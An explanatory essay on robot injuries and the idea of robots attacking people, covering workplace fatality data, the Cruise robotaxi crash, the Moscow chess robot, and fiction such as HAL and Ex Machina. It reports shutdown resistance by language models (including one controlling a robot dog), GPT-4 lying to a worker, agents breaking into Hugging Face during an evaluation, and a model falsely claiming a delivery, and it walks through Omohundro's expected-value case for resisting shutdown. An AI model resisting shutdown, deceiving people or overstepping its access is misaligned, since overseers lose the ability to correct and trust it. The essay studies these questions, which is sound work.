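A robot may injure a person who is in its way, and headlines sometimes call this an attack. An attack requires an aim, so whether the word fits depends on what the robot's controller was doing at the time. Investigators have determined this for many workplace accidents and a few famous ones.

### Deaths and injuries at work

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths in 26 years. The robot was fixed in place in 34 cases, and in 32 it hit the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened while someone was maintaining the robot. Where the records describe the maintenance, it was mostly clearing jams, cleaning sensors or looking for faults.

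These jobs are dangerous because a robot that has stopped may only be paused. If a blocked sensor has paused the program and a worker goes in without cutting the power, clearing the sensor can restart the machine. Layne describes a driverless forklift that restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. In the first American death that Layne records, at a car plant in 1979, an arm that retrieved parts hit a worker and kept working, and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes. An arm on a fixed program can keep working after it hits someone because it has no internal state that represents a person.

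Accidents in South Korea follow a similar pattern. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, examined 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. In 52% of them the robot caught or crushed someone, and another 36% were collisions. Maintenance was under way in 43% of the accidents. Another 46% happened during operation, but typically while workers were doing something unusual, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly.

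Lee and colleagues class unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 of the accidents. That number partly depends on where they chose to look for causes, because a worker can reach a moving arm only if nothing in the workplace prevents it. After a die-casting worker died in 1984, the American public health agency CDC (1985) found that the back of the robot could crush someone against a fixed pole, and that none of the workers seemed to have recognised the danger.

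Less serious injuries are far more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. Many had little to do with a robot's movements. In 202 claims the robot had no power, and about a fifth of all claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting parts. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period, and the risk per robot probably fell even more, since the number of robots presumably grew. Suresh and colleagues think safety standards may have helped reduce claims.

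*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 severe American accidents and found that fixed robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused fractures of the legs and feet.

All these counts are rough. The official codes don't separate robots from other machines, so Layne and Suresh and colleagues had to search for words such as "robot" and then read each description. A keyword search alone picks up too much. One entry in *Accident Search Results*, a list from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, is an employee who died of natural causes. The official codes also have no category for a machine that meant to hurt someone. Ohio's list, for example, includes violence only by people or animals, so the statistics alone couldn't reveal a hostile robot. How the machines work is better evidence against hostility. Most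 of those in Layne's study appear to have been traditional industrial robots, which usually run fixed programs.

### The Cruise robotaxi

A robotaxi has internal states that stand for people, which complicates the best-known robotaxi accident. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Fortune (2024) reported that it "dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries".

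Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the robotaxi correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains that the robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her. She then fell out of view of its laser scanner, but her feet and lower legs were still visible to a side camera. The software briefly detected them but neither classified them as belonging to a person nor tracked them.

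The software also misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over to the kerb. Fox Business adds that the car failed to register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. It therefore moved forward about 6 metres at 12.4 km/h, which takes about two seconds. Carsifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* describes the car as "pursuing the prescribed goal" of its manoeuvre. This is fairly accurate, since the car had a goal in the action-based sense, but the goal was to get out of traffic, and the information it was acting on no longer included the woman.

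The manoeuvre was a safety measure, and after a real side collision it might have been the right one. The car's information did not include the woman, so a stronger preference for avoiding pedestrians would not have helped. The public evidence for this account has limits. Exponent was working for Cruise, and Koopman (2024), a safety analysis of the crash, notes that Exponent's published report is redacted.

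California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise acknowledges that this was partly because the state's motor vehicle department said the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting on the morning after the crash.

### The chess robot in Moscow

In July 2022 a chess-playing robot arm broke a seven-year-old boy's finger at a tournament in Moscow. *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (Associated Press, 2022) reported that the robot "grabbed the finger" of its opponent, which makes it sound as if the robot wanted the finger.

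A video appears to show a chess-playing robot's arm taking one of a boy's pieces off the board, and the boy quickly moving another piece onto the same square. According to The Washington Times (2022), the arm then moved to grab the new piece and closed on his finger instead. People needed about 15 seconds to free him. PC Gamer's *A chess-playing robot broke a kid's finger* also reports that the boy moved before the robot had finished.

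According to GDN Online, an official of the Moscow Chess Federation said that the child had "apparently violated" the safety rules. But the federation had rented the robot and had an interest in blaming someone else. A machine that plays against children should also be safe when a child moves too soon. No technical investigation appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the arm was responding to the new piece or repeating a fixed movement. Either way, nothing stopped the gripper when it met a finger. A sensor that detected hands over the board, or a gripper too weak to injure anyone, would probably have prevented the fracture without changing how the robot played chess.

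### Humanoids that seemed to attack

A video that spread in May 2025 shows a Unitree H1, a Chinese humanoid robot, hanging from a crane in a factory. It suddenly flails its arms and legs, knocks over equipment and makes two men back away. *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* (Ngo, 2025) calls this an attack in its headline. *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that the robot "unexpectedly attacked an engineer" but attributes this to a fault in the robot's automatic corrections.

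The cause of that incident remains uncertain. New Atlas suggests that the tether on the robot's head may have produced readings like those of a fall, which the controller then tried to correct, but this is a guess. Accounts also differ on how the episode ended. Ngo reports that one of the men regained control by adjusting the support, while the OECD's AI-generated summary says that only a complete power shutdown stopped the robot.

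A similar video from July 2025 shows an H1 humanoid robot thrashing violently. Its handler, Cix Liv, who develops robots for remote-controlled fights, first wrote that the H1 had "completely lost his mind". VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports that he later blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Nobody has independently verified the video, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

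Liv's explanation fits how such controllers work. A standing robot corrects a lean by pushing against the floor. If it is hanging in the air, the same motion moves the leg but doesn't straighten the body, so the controller keeps correcting. Each kick also makes the body swing, which creates new errors to correct. If the training never included a hanging robot, the network's commands could become very erratic.

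An attacking robot would also have turned towards the engineers if they had moved to its other side, whereas one that was failing to balance would have gone on flailing as before. Nobody ran this test, but neither account describes blows aimed at anyone. In August 2026, humanoids preparing for two events in Beijing thrashed about, crashed into barriers and broke at the waist, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026). Its summary describes these as technical failures and doesn't use the word "attack".

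### Routines that protect the robot

Engineers program robots to avoid damage. A robot vacuum docks before its battery is empty, reverses when its bumper hits a wall, and backs away from stairs when a sensor underneath no longer detects light reflected from the floor. An industrial arm may stop when a motor has to work unusually hard, which protects the arm and sometimes a person.

Each routine responds to one kind of sensor reading. A black rug reflects so little light that the vacuum's stair sensor can register it as a drop, and the vacuum then won't cross a safe floor. Yet the same vacuum may drive into a puddle that will ruin its electronics. It also switches off when its owner presses the power button, although being switched off would be as bad as a flat battery for a machine that wanted to keep running.

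A general concern to survive would connect these cases. The robot would have to represent its own continued operation, recognise new threats to it, and choose among different ways of avoiding them. If its docking routine were deleted, an ordinary robot vacuum would stop when its battery ran out, but a robot with this general concern might look for another way to stay charged, such as waiting by a person who could recharge it.

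Even a general kind of self-preservation need not involve a fear of death. Fisher argues in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that engineers could build self-preservation into AI systems without making them dangerous to people. The more worrying possibility is that self-preservation might appear in a machine without anyone building it in.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The American computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that this would happen in capable enough machines of almost any design. His example is also a chess-playing robot, which he claims "will resist being turned off" unless its designers take special care.

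The argument starts with a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess games. The robot can predict the effects of its actions, and it chooses the action it expects to serve the goal best. A robot that is switched off wins no games. So if the robot predicts that someone is about to switch it off and has a way to prevent this, prevention will usually score higher than doing nothing, but only because staying on lets the robot play and win more chess.

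Suppose each win is worth 1 point and the robot expects to win 100 more games if it stays on. Letting someone switch it off is worth 0 points. If trying to block the switch has a 30% chance of success, it is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 points, so the robot tries. Its designers could subtract 50 points for interfering with the switch. Trying to block it would then be worth −20 points, and the robot would let the person switch it off. But if the robot finds a method that works 60% of the time, trying is worth 60 − 50 = 10 points and it resists again.

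Nothing in this calculation represents anger, fear or dislike of the person at the switch. The robot could harm people because its goal gives them no weight, as Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2013), points out. The same calculation favours gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing the robot's goal, since a robot reprogrammed to play draughts would win fewer chess games. *The Basic AI Drives* calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

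Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses self-improvement to extend the argument to machines that don't start out calculating like this. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting fuel. Omohundro expects that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself will remove such faults, and so become more and more like an ideal maximiser of its goal.

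### Which robots meet the conditions

The argument applies only to a robot that has a goal shutdown would interfere with, represents the possibility of shutdown, can act to prevent it, and chooses actions by their predicted results. The table shows whether the last three conditions hold for the kinds of robot described earlier. Some entries are judgements based on published designs.

| Robot | Chooses by predicted results | Represents being switched off | Has an action that could prevent it |
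|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | No | No | No |
| Robot vacuum | Only among routes | No | It could drive away, but its planner doesn't consider this |
| Robotaxi | Mostly among manoeuvres for the near future | Probably not in its driving planner | Probably none that the planner considers |
| Arm with a VLA trained by imitation | Usually not | Unknown | It could push a hand away |
| Robot with a language model as planner | Sometimes, in its written reasoning | Yes, in words | Depends on its tools |

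The Moscow chess robot had much the same task as Omohundro's imaginary one, but it broke its opponent's finger because of how its arm moved. There is no sign that it could have represented an off switch. No robot known to be in use rewrites its own controller to remove irrational preferences. The closest match to Omohundro's robot is one that uses a language model as its planner, and few of these are used outside laboratories and pilot projects.

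Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), the website of a research group at Utrecht University, raises an objection that explains most of the table. A chess program searches among chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. More computing power would let it search more moves but would never lead it to consider disabling a switch. The objection is right about vacuums and route planners, but it is much weaker for a language model, whose designers don't list its possible plans in advance and which may be able to edit files or send messages as well as move a robot.

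Human Progress objects that the argument treats machines too much like living things. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas designers can give machines goals that are conditional and under outside control. But Omohundro's chess example doesn't depend on evolution, because the robot's reason to survive comes from its goal of playing chess. The point about conditional goals is stronger, since a robot whose goal is to play until someone tells it to stop loses nothing by stopping then. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this, because such a goal counteracts the drive. The disagreement is mostly about how reliably engineers can give robots such goals, and trained systems like the CoinRun character sometimes learn a different goal from the one their designers intended.

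### Evidence about shutdown

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown, and that telling it to allow shutdown made this rarer but didn't eliminate it in simulation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that some language models without robot bodies also sometimes resist shutdown in order to complete a task.

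In one of Palisade's software tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have resisted shutdown because its instructions were ambiguous, not because it wished to live. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers made clear that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared.

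This is evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, but it is consistent with Omohundro's argument, since his chess robot also resists being switched off only because of its task. It also suggests that clear instructions can sometimes counteract the tendency, although Palisade's result with the robot dog shows that they may not always be enough. Google DeepMind's evidence comes from one model in one setting, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what produced its behaviour.

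Researchers could separate the two explanations by arranging for shutdown not to interfere with the robot's task. They could announce the shutdown after the robot has finished its patrol, or tell it that an identical machine will take over. A robot that resists only to complete its patrol should then stop resisting, while one concerned with its own survival should resist as much as before.

Systems can also do harm for the sake of a task when nobody is threatening to switch them off. In July 2026, OpenAI's software agents, which were not robots, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

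The design of a robot's off switch matters as much as the robot's goal. If shutdown is only a software command, a planner that can edit the software may be able to disable it. Industrial robots commonly have an emergency stop on a separate circuit that cuts power to the motors whatever the program is doing. A planner can't disable that stop by rewriting code.

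## Fictional robots compared with real ones

The word "robot" comes from a play in which robots kill almost everyone on Earth, and hostile robots have been common in fiction ever since. Writers decide what these robots want and understand, so nobody has to test them. To make a robot turn on people, a writer has to give it a motive and the abilities to act on that motive, and we can check real robots for each of these.

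### Motives for turning on people

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920, is about a factory that makes artificial workers from living matter rather than metal. Their designer left out everything that doesn't help with work, so the first robots want nothing and don't fear death. Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, wants to give them pain, because a robot that feels none will put its hand in a machine and break a finger. Later he makes some of them more human at the request of Helena, who hopes this will stop them hating people. One robot, Radius, refuses to work for people who do nothing but give orders, and wants to be their master. When the robots revolt, they spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. They revolt because they resent servitude and want to rule, and Čapek had to give them feelings before they could have these motives.

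HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has a different motive. When HAL reports a fault that the two waking astronauts can't find, they shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips through the window. It kills one of them outside the ship, cuts off life support to the hibernating crew and refuses to let the other astronaut back in, saying the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. The film leaves HAL's reasons ambiguous, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel explains them. HAL's makers built it to report information accurately, but its orders were to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts. If the crew were dead, HAL would no longer have to lie to them. The threat of disconnection makes the conflict urgent, and in the film HAL says it is afraid as the surviving astronaut removes its modules.

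In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence network called Skynet comes to regard all people as a threat, not just the enemy, and starts a nuclear war. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet attacked when its operators tried to switch it off. The robot of the title has no such motive and no quarrel with the woman Skynet sends it to kill. In the sequel, people reprogram a robot of the same model, and it protects the woman's son as persistently as the first one hunted her.

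Ava, the humanoid in *Ex Machina* (2014), wants to escape. Her maker, Nathan, keeps her locked in his house and plans to replace her with a newer model. He brings in a programmer, Caleb, supposedly to judge whether she has a mind. Ava persuades Caleb that she cares for him and that Nathan is lying, and Caleb secretly reprograms the locks. Nathan then admits that the escape was the real test. He gave Ava one way out, which she could use only by understanding Caleb and manipulating him. This is much like the tests of goal-directed behavior that psychologists run on rats, but Nathan did not plan for Ava to succeed so completely. She and another robot kill him, and she leaves Caleb trapped inside.

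### Obedient robots

The American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers, and wrote about robots as engineered products with safeguards. His story "Runaround" (1942) was the first to state his Three Laws of Robotics explicitly. Under the First Law, a robot must not injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction. Under the Second, it must obey people unless that conflicts with the First. Under the Third, it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others.

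In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. Speedy doesn't return, and they find it circling the pool. They had given the order casually, so it has little force, while Speedy's makers had strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive. The danger grows as Speedy gets closer to the pool. Asimov gives no formula, but a simple one would be

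net pull towards the pool = strength of the order − weight on self-protection / distance

If the order has a strength of 4 and the weight is 200, the two terms cancel at 50 m, and Speedy gets no closer. If the makers double the weight to 400, Speedy stops at 100 m. The engineers first increase the danger, which only moves Speedy to a different distance. One of them then walks out into the deadly heat, and the First Law outweighs everything else.

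Real robots can get stuck in much the same way as Speedy. One long-established steering method treats the destination as pulling the robot and obstacles as pushing it away, and the robot may stop wherever these forces cancel out.

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world economy make small errors that turn out to be deliberate. The errors weaken people who oppose the machines, which have concluded that humanity would suffer without them. The machines protect themselves for the sake of a goal, as Omohundro's chess robot does, and they deceive people without any ill will.

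The robot in *WALL-E* (2008) keeps compacting rubbish on an abandoned Earth, collects trinkets and falls in love with another robot. The film's villain is a ship's autopilot that follows a centuries-old order never to return to Earth. WALL-E is gentle, but he is no closer to a real robot than Radius is, since nobody has evidence that a working robot feels lonely or resentful. Stories about helpful machines are also far older than the word "robot". The Royal Society traces the imagining of intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, in which golden attendants help the lame god Hephaestus to walk.

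Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity, and they hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will fulfil their desires but fear that people will stop needing one another. They also hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rise up. Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope to its fear. The hostile robot is therefore one of the four fears, and *R.U.R.* itself depicts others. Before its robots revolt, they have taken over people's work, and people have stopped having children.

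*Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* responds to this scheme with a gender-based reading. *Ex Machina* shows why such a reading might matter. Nathan designed Ava to look like a woman Caleb would find attractive, so the same machine represents both a man's hope of gratification and a captive's reason to rebel.

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) presented the four hopes and four fears as eight claims to a sample of the British public. Only two claims, that AI would make life easier and that it would make life longer, caused more excitement than concern. When asked to explain what AI was, a quarter of respondents took it to mean robots.

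### What a hostile robot would need

Together, these stories rely on seven capacities: lasting goals of the robot's own, a model of itself, concern for its survival, an understanding of what people think, long-range planning, deception and resentment. Some plots would work with fewer. HAL doesn't need to resent anyone, and Skynet can start a war without deceiving its operators. But if HAL couldn't work out what the astronauts are planning, it would have no reason to act when it does.

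In the table, "present" means a general ability that works across many situations, and "partial" means a narrower version that still affects what the robot does. "Absent" means the usual designs don't provide for the capacity, and "untested" means nobody appears to have run a suitable test on such a robot. The entries are judgements based on published designs and experiments.

| Capacity | Factory arm | Robot vacuum | Robotaxi | VLA-driven humanoid | Robot run by a language model |
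|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting goals of its own | Absent | Partial | Partial | Untested | Untested |
| Model of itself | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Concern for survival | Absent | Absent | Absent | Untested | Partial |
| Understanding of what people think | Absent | Absent | Partial | Untested | Partial |
| Long-range planning | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
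| Deception | Absent | Absent | Absent | Untested | Untested |
| Resentment | Absent | Absent | Absent | Untested | Untested |

None of the entries is "present", and some of the "partial" ones are much more modest than the name of the capacity suggests. The vacuum's goal of docking and the robotaxi's goal of avoiding collisions last from one trip to the next, but engineers set both. A factory arm's model of itself contains the lengths of its segments, and a language model's may be only a written description of its wheels. Ava knows far more about herself, including that Nathan may erase her memories and what she would lose.

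Real robots also have a limited understanding of people. HAL recognises a plan that the astronauts are trying to hide from it, whereas a robotaxi may predict where a pedestrian is heading without representing what she believes. The 2025 language models tested in Butter-Bench failed to detect that the person who had asked for butter had left.

The "partial" for survival in the last column comes from Palisade Research's robot dog. The dog most likely resisted shutdown to finish its task, which would make it more like HAL than like a frightened animal. The vacuum gets "absent" because its separate protective routines don't amount to a general concern for survival.

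Language models can deceive people in software. OpenAI reported in 2023 that, during a test, GPT-4 asked a worker to solve an online puzzle for it and falsely said it had a vision impairment. This does not establish whether a robot run by such a model would mislead someone about what it was doing in a room. Grok 4 falsely announced that it had delivered the butter, but this may have been a mistake. To show deception, researchers would need evidence that the robot had the correct information and that it gave the false report more often when the truth would interfere with its task.

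Resentment is harder still to establish, and angry sentences are poor evidence for it, because a language model can write them for any character. Researchers could have one person repeatedly knock objects out of a robot's gripper while another hands objects to it, then let the robot work near both of them the next day. If it avoided the first person, it might only have learned that its grasps fail near him. A resentful robot would try to make him worse off even when that made its own task harder, for example by taking a longer route to block his way. The robot would also need some memory of the previous day, and many controllers start each run without any.

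Many entries in the humanoid column are "untested" because most of the evidence about VLAs comes from research arms. An untested entry doesn't mean that humanoids probably have the capacity. The hostile robots of fiction need several capacities working towards the same end in one machine. A robotaxi that plans a route and predicts what pedestrians will do has two partial capacities from the table, but its planner doesn't use those predictions to outwit anyone.

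### How people rate real and fictional robots

People may still see more in a real robot than the table supports. In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 thesis based on eleven experiments, Jacobs found that people ascribe both agency and experience to a wide range of robots and AI systems, including language models. In one experiment, lonelier people ascribed more experience to language models, but not more agency. The link between loneliness and ascribed experience depended on how much people had used the models.

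Jacobs and two colleagues compared real and fictional robots directly in a study published in 2022. The study by Gray and colleagues described earlier included only one robot, Kismet, which seemed unlikely to represent all robots. Participants in the 2022 study rated 24 characters, including humans, animals, robots and inanimate objects, for agency and experience. They rated the robots as a group below humans on both, but their ratings differed significantly from one robot to another, even when the researchers left out the fictional ones.

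High ratings for a fictional robot can be accurate within its story. WALL-E, for example, feels lonely in his film, so a viewer who rates him high for experience has understood it. Ratings of real robots are more informative, and the variation among them suggests that people don't apply a single idea of "the robot" to every robot.

Age was also an important factor in the ratings, and Jacobs and colleagues suggest that each generation may be more willing than the last to accept that robots can act and feel. A survey done at one time can't establish this, because young people may change their minds as they get older. The choice of two scales also matters. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) notes that other researchers divide perceived minds into one, three or five dimensions, although a study of robots found the same two as Gray and colleagues.

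A single machine can also be both a real robot and a fictional one. Clark and Fischer argue in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* that people treat social robots as depictions of characters, much as they treat puppets. On this view, a visitor who asks a reception robot how it is today is talking to a character that its makers invented. That character may be cheerful and fond of visitors, while the controller that moves the robot's legs has nothing corresponding to either trait. The visitor is confused only if she expects the character's kindness to make the robot move safely around her.

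### Whether stories shape expectations

The evidence that films make people afraid of robots is mixed. *Optimus Primed* (Banks, 2020) surveyed 410 US residents, a roughly representative sample with an average age of 46. Participants first described in their own words what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. They then named as many robot characters as they could remember, up to three each from print, screen and interactive media, and rated how good each one was and how much sympathy they felt for it. Common answers included the Terminator, WALL-E and the droids from *Star Wars*. Finally, they watched a video of a real talking humanoid, which the study called Ray, and rated its mind, their trust in it and whether they would work on a project with it.

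Most descriptions were quite sober. In their answers, 77.6% of people mentioned performing tasks and 71.5% mentioned programming. Just after recalling a list of film characters, they gave the robot Ray an average of only 2.42 out of 7 for emotional capacities, compared with 5.02 for ability to interact with its surroundings and 5.81 for dependence on its programming.

Banks found no link between the number of characters people recalled and either their descriptions of robots or their ratings of Ray. However, the published statistics imply that these two calculations included only 49 of the 410 participants, so Banks could easily have missed a modest effect. Using nearly the whole sample, Banks did find a link between how people felt about the characters and how they rated Ray. Those who remembered good and sympathetic robots tended to ascribe more feeling to Ray, trust it more and agree to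 work with it. The link was weak, with the two sets of ratings sharing about 7% of their variation.

Even that link may exist because someone who is inclined to like machines is more likely both to sympathise with WALL-E and to trust Ray, rather than because fiction has an effect. Banks also cites an earlier study by Sundar and colleagues, in which people who recalled more film robots were less anxious about robots, particularly if the characters were humanlike and sympathetic. Any effect of stories may therefore depend on which robots people remember.

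In a thesis on attitudes to robots, Naneva presents evidence that people picture robots in different ways, and that these differences may partly explain why their attitudes vary. It is not yet known whether contact with real robots changes those attitudes.

An experiment could separate a film's effect on its viewers from differences between the people who choose to watch it. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch *Ex Machina*, *WALL-E* or a film without robots, and a week later ask them to predict what a real robot will do. For example, they might show participants a home robot that usually clears every mug from the table, and ask what it will do when its owner tells it to leave the blue one. People who watched *Ex Machina* might expect the robot to understand the request and perhaps to have its own reasons for ignoring it. The researchers could then run the robot and check whose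 predictions were wrong. Attitude scales can't measure this, because people can like a robot and still predict its behavior badly.

### What the stories are good for

One complaint about hostile robots in fiction is that they draw attention to malice. HAL kills the astronauts because it understands what they intend to do. The Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman because its software had lost track of her, and industrial arms have crushed workers they had no way to detect. Someone who fears a robot like HAL might ask whether a new machine could turn against its owner instead of asking whether it stops when it touches a hand, which would be more useful.

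Stories can also influence decisions about AI. Cave and Dihal argue that ideas about AI can affect how people develop, deploy and regulate it even when those ideas have little to do with the technology. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal calls it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's Laws, because the Laws are a storytelling device. Asimov needed laws that would fail in interesting ways, and they contain no method for recognising from a camera image that a person is about to come to harm. Beth Singler, also quoted there, objects that most stories about AI are by and for young white men, and thinks this directly influences researchers and their work.

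Fictional robots can also harm discussion of serious risks. Slate's *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?* (2017) observes that a reader who took alarming articles at face value would imagine something like HAL or Skynet. That reader might dismiss every warning about AI because machines don't feel hatred, although Omohundro's argument doesn't require them to.

When George Bernard Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others discussed Čapek's play in London, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. He did not offer the play as a forecast. If it is read as a play about people, its account of owners who treat workers as equipment doesn't depend on whether anyone can build a robot like Radius.

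Some engineering problems also appeared in fiction before engineers faced them. Dr Gall wanted robots to feel pain for the same reason that engineers now fit robot arms with sensors that stop a motor under unusual strain, though the robot doesn't need to feel pain for this to work. "Runaround" described a robot caught between a weak order and a strong safeguard long before anyone had to decide how much weight a delivery robot should give to each. As in the story, the fault lies in how the rules combine, since each rule looks sensible by itself.

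HAL's conflict could arise today in a reception robot that uses a language model. Suppose its manufacturer tells it to answer visitors truthfully, but the company that rents it tells it not to reveal that an office is about to close. A visitor who works in that office then asks whether her job is safe. Unlike HAL, the robot has no need to kill anyone, but it may lie, reveal the secret or give a confused answer, and its makers may not know in advance which it will do. They can reduce the risk by letting it say that it can't discuss the matter, an option HAL's orders left out, and by testing it with the visitor's question beforehand.
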